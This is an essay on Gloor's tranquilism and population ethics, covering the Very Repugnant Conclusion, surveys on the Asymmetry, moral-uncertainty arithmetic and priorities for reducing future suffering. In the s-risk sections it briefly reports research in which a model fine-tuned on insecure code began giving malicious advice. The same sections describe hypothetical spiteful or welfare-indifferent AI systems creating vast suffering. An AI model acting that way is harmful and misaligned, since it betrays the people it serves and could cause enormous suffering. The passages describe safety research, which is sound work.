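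Offsetting has its own unwelcome result, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the Very Repugnant Conclusion. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius 2009) describes it as the conclusion that a population with very high welfare is worse than one that combines people who are suffering with enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose a billion people each have a welfare of +100, for a total of 100 billion. In another world, a billion people live in torment at −100, alongside a crowd at +1. If we simply add up welfare, the second world is better once the crowd exceeds 200 billion.

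The table compares four views on these cases, treating each view as if nothing else mattered.

| Question | Hedonism with offsetting | Tranquilism | Antifrustrationism | Pleasure is good but cannot offset torment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better, the paradise with a pinprick or an empty world? | The paradise | The empty world | The empty world | The paradise |
| Is a painless death bad for a happy person who wants to live? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
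| Can enough barely good lives make up for a billion lives of torment? | Yes | No | No | No |

Most people would probably prefer the answers in the last column. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a good reason to doubt simple offsetting, but it does not favour tranquilism over a view that keeps pleasure as a good. Defenders of the view in the last column have to explain at what point suffering becomes too severe to offset, and why slightly milder suffering spread over far more people should not count for more. Those problems are hard, but they seem easier to accept than the claim that a pinprick can make an otherwise perfect world worse than an empty one.

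Tranquilists may still face repugnant conclusions. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that such results are more common among theories of population ethics than scholars had believed. A response from the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the very repugnant version of their argument assumes positive welfare, which minimalists reject, but accepts that a slightly wider definition yields versions for minimalist views too. For example, a tranquilist who simply adds up cravings must say that the discomfort of enough people in tight shoes is worse than one person's torture. Gloor gives no rule for adding cravings, so his theory neither implies this result nor rules it out.

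Gloor makes two replies to the pinprick and killing cases. The first is that every theory of population ethics has counterintuitive implications. Arrhenius proved in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003) that no ranking of populations can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. One condition is avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and another is that adding people with good lives while benefiting everyone who already exists should not make things worse. A tranquilist can say that no life has positive welfare, so the second of these conditions never applies. But people who find that condition attractive have ordinary happy lives in mind, and under tranquilism, adding enough of those lives would make things worse because each contains small cravings. The theorem means that tranquilism can't be rejected just for having counterintuitive implications, but it doesn't show that we should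 accept the implication that no world is better than an empty one.

The other reply is that tranquilism covers only experiences, and other reasons can override it. The ten billion people want to go on living. Their goals may matter in themselves, and even if they don't, people with different values have good reason to cooperate instead of killing each other.

This reply lets someone hold a moral view that includes tranquilism without approving of the killing, but only because their other values forbid it. Gloor can accept this, since he never offered tranquilism as a complete morality. Hedonists need other values too, because a hedonist who counted only experiences would have to favour painlessly ending any world whose future held more pain than pleasure.

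But the need for cooperation is the weaker of the two supporting reasons. Murder seems wrong because of what it does to the victim, and the need for cooperation does not capture that. It also gives little reason to spare those who have nothing to offer in return. The idea that people's goals matter in themselves explains the wrongness of killing much better, but it does not cover a contented animal with no plans for the future. Tranquilism combined with respect for goals seems to imply that killing the animal painlessly would do it no harm. Many people would disagree, and the natural explanation is that the animal would have gone on enjoying its life.

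Appealing to goals also restores some of pleasure's importance. Many people have a considered goal of enjoying themselves, and if their goals matter, so does whether they achieve this one. For people who already exist, a view that combines tranquilism with respect for goals may often agree with hedonism in practice. The two differ most over people who do not exist yet and have no goals to respect, which is where Gloor thinks tranquilism matters most.

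### MacAskill's happy children

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that if creating a life of suffering is bad, creating a flourishing one should be good. He thinks any argument for the first claim supports the second equally well. He asks readers to picture some happy children, imagine their happiness continuing through lives full of love and accomplishment, and consider whether the world is at least a little better for their existence.

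Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) that many arguments support only the first claim. One is that suffering is a problem for the person who suffers, while the absence of pleasure is not a problem for someone who never exists. Tranquilism is another, since it explains why a miserable life is bad without implying that any life is good in itself.

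Vinding also thinks the example of the children is ambiguous. Because the children already exist, readers may be judging that it is good for their lives to continue, a claim most defenders of the Asymmetry accept. And even if new happy lives are good, it doesn't follow that they can outweigh lives of extreme suffering.

Vinding is right that MacAskill's claim about "any argument" is too strong. But showing that one of the two claims could be true and the other false does not show that this is the case. We can also easily remove the ambiguity by imagining an uninhabited planet and asking whether it would be better if a happy community came into existence there. Many people would still say yes, and a tranquilist has to persuade them that they are mistaken or are thinking about something other than the value of the new experiences.

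### What people say about adding happy lives

Spears (2020), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, tested whether ordinary people share the Asymmetry. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who were undecided about having a third. They classified possible facts about the new child as ethical reasons for having it, ethical reasons against, or ethically irrelevant. In two studies, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 percent counted a very happy life as a reason in favour and a very unhappy life as a reason against. Only 12.5 percent in one study and 15.1 percent in the other gave answers that fit the Asymmetry.

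Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, doubts that these answers show what they seem to. A happy child might bring joy to its parents and siblings. Learning that it will be happy also removes worries, such as the fear of a severe illness, and participants had no way to distinguish this from a reason to create the child for its own sake. Nor could they express the view, held by some philosophers, that the joys in a life can weaken the reasons against creating it without being reasons in favour. (Tranquilists could not use this view to defend having children unless they explained how joy can weaken those reasons without being good in itself.) Aaron adds that in Spears's other two studies, which asked about quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10, at most about 47 percent counted even a perfect 10 as a reason in favour.

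Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, responds that the Asymmetry is hardly an intuition that comes before theory if isolating it takes this much philosophical care. Participants who solved tricky arithmetic questions were also more likely to reject the Asymmetry. Aaron's objections make the 74 percent look too high, but they are not evidence that most people consider a child's future happiness irrelevant.

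In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) avoided the family setting. They asked 369 people to imagine adding one person to a world and to rate the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Half imagined an empty world, and half imagined one with ten billion people whose lives were neutral.

| Person added | Empty world | World of ten billion |
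|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Participants judged that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy one worsened it. The result for an empty world matters most, because that world contains no parents or siblings who could benefit. However, the researchers had described happiness on a scale from −100 to +100 with a neutral point in the middle, so participants were judging it within a hedonist framework that tranquilists reject.

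In other studies from the same project, participants gave suffering more weight. When Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people what proportion of happiness would make a world or its inhabitants' lives worthwhile, the average answer was about 75 percent. Participants may only have imagined torture as more intense than falling in love. In another study, the researchers stipulated that mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense, and participants still wanted about 62 percent of the population to be happy. But the most common answer was 51 percent, which is what a simple offsetting view implies.

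Population size also affected participants' judgements. They slightly preferred a population of one billion happy people to one of ten billion, whereas most theories that add up happiness would favour the larger one. When the people were unhappy, participants strongly preferred the smaller population. In a pilot study, people wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* emphasises this result.

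Stijn Bruers, one of the reviewers in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence that people reject the Asymmetry, because their answers may depend on which populations they have to choose between. His caution seems fair, given how much the framing changed the results. The surveys suggest that most people think happy lives add something and that suffering counts for more. This fits a moderate suffering-focused view much better than tranquilism, but it does not refute tranquilism, since most respondents had probably never considered the theory.

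### Gloor's later framework

In 2022 Gloor proposed a way of doing population ethics without an objective axiology, a theory of what is good regardless of anyone's interests or goals. In his view, things are valuable only in relation to those interests and goals. He argues that everyone should follow a minimal morality of respecting other people's goals, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk". People who also want to do the most altruistic thing they can have to decide what that means.

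When the number of people is fixed, their goals give a fairly clear answer, but when we decide whom to create, our choice determines what goals there will be. Gloor imagines possible people pleading with their creators. One asks for the best chance of a happy existence and accepts some risk of a bad one. Another would not mind never existing and asks the creators to minimise the risk of a bad life. Gloor thinks there is no objectively correct way to choose between these pleas. He considers it defensible to focus on people who already exist or certainly will, to create happy lives, or to give priority to avoiding bad ones. He compares this to athletic fitness, which means different things for a sprinter and a marathon runner.

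Minimal morality applies whichever of these aims a person adopts. It forbids killing people against their will to save them from future suffering, and destroying an existing paradise because of a pinprick. But altruists may reasonably disagree about whether to create a new paradise with a pinprick in it, although Gloor thinks the wishes of existing people might settle the question in favour of creating it.

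If this framework is right, tranquilism seems to be one defensible account of what it means to care about possible people, not a theory everyone must accept. It would suit those who sympathise with the person asking to avoid a bad life. A tranquilist could decline to create the paradise without thinking that someone who created it had made a mistake. Gloor already rejected objective moral truths in the 2017 essay, so this is a smaller concession than it may seem.

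Tranquilism could also help to explain one of the framework's judgments. In the 2017 essay, Gloor asks about deliberately creating a person who prefers any amount of suffering to not existing. In 2022 he answers that such a person could still complain if their creators had destined them for constant misery. This complaint is hard to explain by looking only at the person's stated preference. A tranquilist can say that at each moment the person needs their experience to be different, even though they would rather exist than not.

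## What follows for work on risks of vast future suffering

Gloor does not discuss risks of vast future suffering in the 2017 essay. He wrote about them elsewhere with David Althaus, under the name "s-risks", and the organisation that published the essay works mainly on preventing them. To get from tranquilism to that work, one needs roughly four premises:

1. Happy lives add no value that could make up for suffering.
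2. The future may contain far more sentient beings than have lived so far.
3. Enormous numbers of those beings could suffer severely.
4. People alive today can make this less likely.

Tranquilism supplies only the first of these premises. The others are claims about the world, and a tranquilist who rejected any of them might do better to work on chronic pain or factory farming.

Hedonists also think s-risks are terrible, so caring about them doesn't require the first premise. The premise matters when deciding how much attention to give s-risks relative to human extinction. A hedonist who expects a mostly happy future would consider extinction an immense loss because of the happiness it would prevent, but a tranquilist wouldn't count that missing happiness as a loss.

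### How suffering could reach an astronomical scale

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth. Althaus and Gloor add that the amount must be significant compared with all the future suffering we should expect and could influence.

A future can contain vast suffering and still be mostly happy. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, so the event hardly reduces what humanity could achieve, and it is not an existential risk in the usual sense. But its victims far outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

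Most routes to an s-risk involve settling space, because that would multiply whatever goes wrong. One route is an advanced AI indifferent to welfare, which might run huge workforces of robots or simulate the history of Earth for research. If some of those systems could suffer, the AI would still create them for even a slight benefit to its goals. Factory farming is a precedent, since farmers do not want the animals to suffer but accept their suffering as a by-product. Another route is conflict, in which one side threatens to create suffering because the other side cares about it. People with a dangerous ideology could also gain lasting control, with or without AI.

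Each route may be unlikely, but only one of them has to happen. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent. (These numbers are only an illustration, and the real routes are probably not independent.)

The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, since an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident. Many people would also try to fill the future with happiness, and very few with misery. This is a good reason to expect more happiness than suffering, and Althaus and Gloor expect this too. It reassures a hedonist much more than a tranquilist, who doesn't think happiness makes up for suffering.

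### The Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities

According to its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's main aim for that year was to build expertise and working relationships with AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes two main lines of research, which continued into 2026.

One concerns the "personas" of language models, meaning groups of character traits that tend to appear together. Researchers from the Center on Long-Term Risk helped show that a model trained to write insecure computer code may also start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They then worked on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and the model shows less of the trait once they remove the instruction. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda*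 connects this work to s-risks by explaining that a sadistic or spiteful AI with great power might create suffering on purpose, which could be much worse than destroying everything of value. By the time of the Center's *Summer Update 2026*, the team had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

The other line concerns safe Pareto improvements, which the Center on Long-Term Risk defines as changes to bargaining strategies that make every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. As a rough analogy, two countries might agree to replace any war they would have fought with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning, so that neither gains bargaining power and nobody dies. The Center hopes that AI systems will use similar arrangements instead of carrying out threats, and in 2026 it began testing whether models are willing to make commitments that would rule out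 such arrangements.

Work on risks of vast future suffering does not depend on tranquilism. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that it bases its focus on "a diverse range of moral views" according to which happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. That claim is much weaker than Gloor's, and someone who thinks bliss is far better than contentment could accept it. The organisation also endorses both a commonsense pluralism about values and cooperation with people who have other priorities.

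Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk seem least sure of the fourth premise, that people can do something about s-risks. Part of the Center's work in 2025 was on how to tell whether an intervention would reduce s-risks or backfire. Its *Research* page also lists a paper by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we often have no idea which action has the best consequences overall. It suggests setting aside the consequences we are clueless about, and concludes that this favours helping in the near term over trying to shape the far future. If this is right, a tranquilist could accept the first three premises and still have little reason to work on s-risks.

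### Adding up mild and severe cravings

Even together, all four premises don't imply that a tranquilist should focus on the worst suffering, because Gloor gives no rule for weighing strong cravings against many mild ones.

This matters a great deal in a large future. Suppose that in the future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, the unhappy beings are in torment, and that a life of torment is a million times as bad as all the small cravings in a happy life. If we simply add up cravings, those of the happy beings are still, in total, 10,000 times as bad as the torment. A tranquilist who reasoned this way would worry more about small cravings in happy lives, such as those caused by impatience or tight shoes, than about 10²⁵ beings in agony.

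Tranquilists could avoid this conclusion by holding that badness rises very steeply with intensity. In this example, a life of torment would have to be more than ten billion times as bad as the cravings in a happy life. That may be true, but a larger happy population would bring the problem back.

Another way is to say that no number of mild cravings can be as bad as torment. Philosophers call this priority lexical, by analogy with a dictionary, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first. The usual objection starts with one person in torment and replaces this with slightly milder suffering for many more people, which seems worse. If we repeat the step often enough, we end with a vast crowd of people with mild aches, which must then be worse than the torment. Anthony DiGiovanni, who now works at the Center, replies that this argument has the same structure as one for gambling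 everything on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, so the many people who reject the gambling argument should be wary of this one. That is a fair point, but it does not show which step is mistaken.

Tranquilists also have a practical reason to focus on severe suffering, because almost everyone wants to prevent torment, while hardly anyone would support a campaign against the minor frustrations of happy people. But this makes the focus on s-risks depend on what other people will support. To say that torment matters more in itself, a tranquilist needs a further claim about intensity, which a hedonist could also adopt.

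### Extinction or suffering: an example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, that its future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering if it survives, and that extinction has a value of 0. For the same money, a donor can either raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or cut the suffering that would occur if humanity survives by 5 percent.

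A symmetric hedonist, who weighs a unit of happiness the same as a unit of suffering, values survival at 980, while a tranquilist who considers only experiences values it at −20.

| Option | Symmetric hedonist | Tranquilist |
|---|---|---|
| Raise survival from 80 to 81 percent | +9.8 | −0.2 |
| Cut suffering by 5 percent | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The second option prevents one unit of suffering if humanity survives, which is 80 percent likely, so both count it as +0.8.

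Suppose the donor is unsure which theory is true. A common proposal is to average each option's value across the theories, weighting each theory by the donor's credence in it (how likely they think it is to be true). With a credence of *p* in tranquilism, the first option is worth 9.8 − 10*p* and the second is always worth 0.8, so the second is better only if *p* is above 90 percent. A donor with 60 percent credence in tranquilism should still work on survival.

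The result changes if the future contains 200 units of suffering instead of 20. The hedonist then values both options at +8. The tranquilist values the first at −2 and the second at +8, so any credence in tranquilism makes reducing suffering the better choice.

The ratio of happiness to suffering therefore matters as much as the choice of theory. At 10 to 1, the donor needs a credence in tranquilism of more than 50 percent to prefer the second option. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement put the ratio at a million to one, which would raise the required credence to 99.9995 percent. Althaus and Gloor think that estimate is far too high, but still expect more happiness than suffering.

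The tranquilist in the table cares only about experiences, which is not the moral view Gloor recommends. Suppose we add a value for the goals of people alive now who want humanity to survive. If that value is above 20 units, the tranquilist also thinks raising the chance of survival is good, and if it is above 100, the tranquilist prefers raising that chance to cutting suffering.

### Whether the theories share a scale

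The averaging assumes that a unit of suffering is equally bad under both theories. Neither theory specifies how its units compare with the other's, although equal weight seems natural because both count the same headache as bad. A tranquilist might think suffering matters ten times as much as a hedonist thinks it does. If we multiply the tranquilist's values by ten, the second option wins when credence in tranquilism exceeds about 47 percent, instead of 90. If we divide them by ten, the threshold rises to about 99 percent.

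Even the hedonist's own scale may not be objective. In an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* collection, Knutsson argues that whether there is more happiness than suffering is a purely factual question only if both are objectively measurable to a very high degree. Most people who have studied measurability doubt that they are. Gloor also doubts, in an endnote, that there is an objectively correct rate for trading happiness against suffering. If there is no such rate, the figures of 1,000 and 20 already contain a value judgment.

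Alternatively, the donor could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the donor's credence in it, and the delegates bargain. The tranquilists might give up their slight opposition to work on survival in return for some money for preventing suffering. The donor would then split the budget without deciding how the theories' units compare. But the delegates still need rules for bargaining, and different rules could give different splits.

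### Would preventing extinction increase suffering?

The example gave extinction a value of 0, but suffering would not necessarily end if humans died out. Wild animals might remain, and another species or an AI might settle space instead. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argues from this that even many people who prioritise suffering should want humanity to survive. Other settlers of space might be crueller than our descendants. Our descendants might also relieve the suffering of wild animals and of beings on other planets. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage international cooperation. For people who value happiness too, the paper adds that future people will probably share the values we would have after careful reflection and will have the technology to act on them.

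DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that this case is not robust. Suppose that humans would cause a great deal of suffering by settling space, and that if we died out, there is a 25 percent chance that someone else would settle it. Those settlers would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as humans for extinction to be the worse outcome. Aliens might also arrive billions of years later and reach less of the universe.

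DiGiovanni also doubts that humans would help wild animals on balance. Many people who oppose factory farming still object to interfering with nature. Even a one-in-a-million chance of humans spreading wildlife, or simulations of it, over a million planets would add as much expected suffering as ending all wild animal suffering on Earth would remove.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion about rescuing beings elsewhere assumes that future agents would put 40 times as many resources into altruistic aims as into opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, and that this change alone reverses the conclusion. There is hardly any evidence for either number, so his reply gives more reason to avoid confidence than to think survival is bad. He draws a similarly modest conclusion, that improving the future is a safer aim than raising or lowering the chance of extinction.

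DiGiovanni firmly rejects the idea that anyone should try to make extinction more likely. Such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values, with whom supporters of that cause have strong reasons to cooperate. They could also cause a catastrophe that falls short of extinction and leaves a more brutal society behind. Moral uncertainty and ordinary rules against harming people are further reasons not to try.

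These reasons are strong, but most of them concern consequences. A tranquilist who also respects people's goals has a more direct reason, which is that billions of people want to live.

### The 2025 debate on extinction and better futures

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether more effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. "We" meant intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that replaced humanity might count as survival. This definition makes extinction less likely than people usually assume. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), one participant put the chance of extinction this century well below 1 percent, while MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1 to 5 percent.

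Several people in the *Discussion Thread* favoured improving the future over preventing extinction because they gave priority to suffering, but others favoured it for different reasons. One of them thought that preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, while improving the future could affect the welfare of an astronomical number of beings if we survive. On this view, creating those beings is not good in itself, but if they will exist anyway, it matters how their lives go.

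The best argument on the other side was about whether anyone can improve the far future. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out in Tremlett's symposium that extinction is permanent, whereas changes to values and institutions may fade. Work on better futures therefore seems to need an event that fixes values in place for a very long time. MacAskill thinks such a "lock-in" is more likely this century than extinction, because advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. This dispute matters to tranquilists because the effects of work to prevent s-risks could also fade.

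MacAskill also argued that few people will work on better futures unless altruists do, since nearly everyone already has a reason to prevent extinction. But work on "better futures" can aim to prevent suffering or to increase flourishing. *Better Futures* makes a case for work on flourishing, and in the symposium MacAskill gave the example of putting resources outside the solar system to their best use. If that means creating many more happy people, tranquilism gives no reason to do it, and the small cravings in those lives count against it. A tranquilist and MacAskill could therefore vote the same way in the debate but disagree about which projects to fund.

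Gloor also commented in the symposium on MacAskill's example of a very happy society that never leaves the solar system. He found it appealing because it would give existing people much of what they want for themselves and their loved ones, and he did not want other moral considerations to swamp that. Existing people's wishes are a reason to prevent extinction as well as s-risks, whether or not the happiness of future people has any value in itself.
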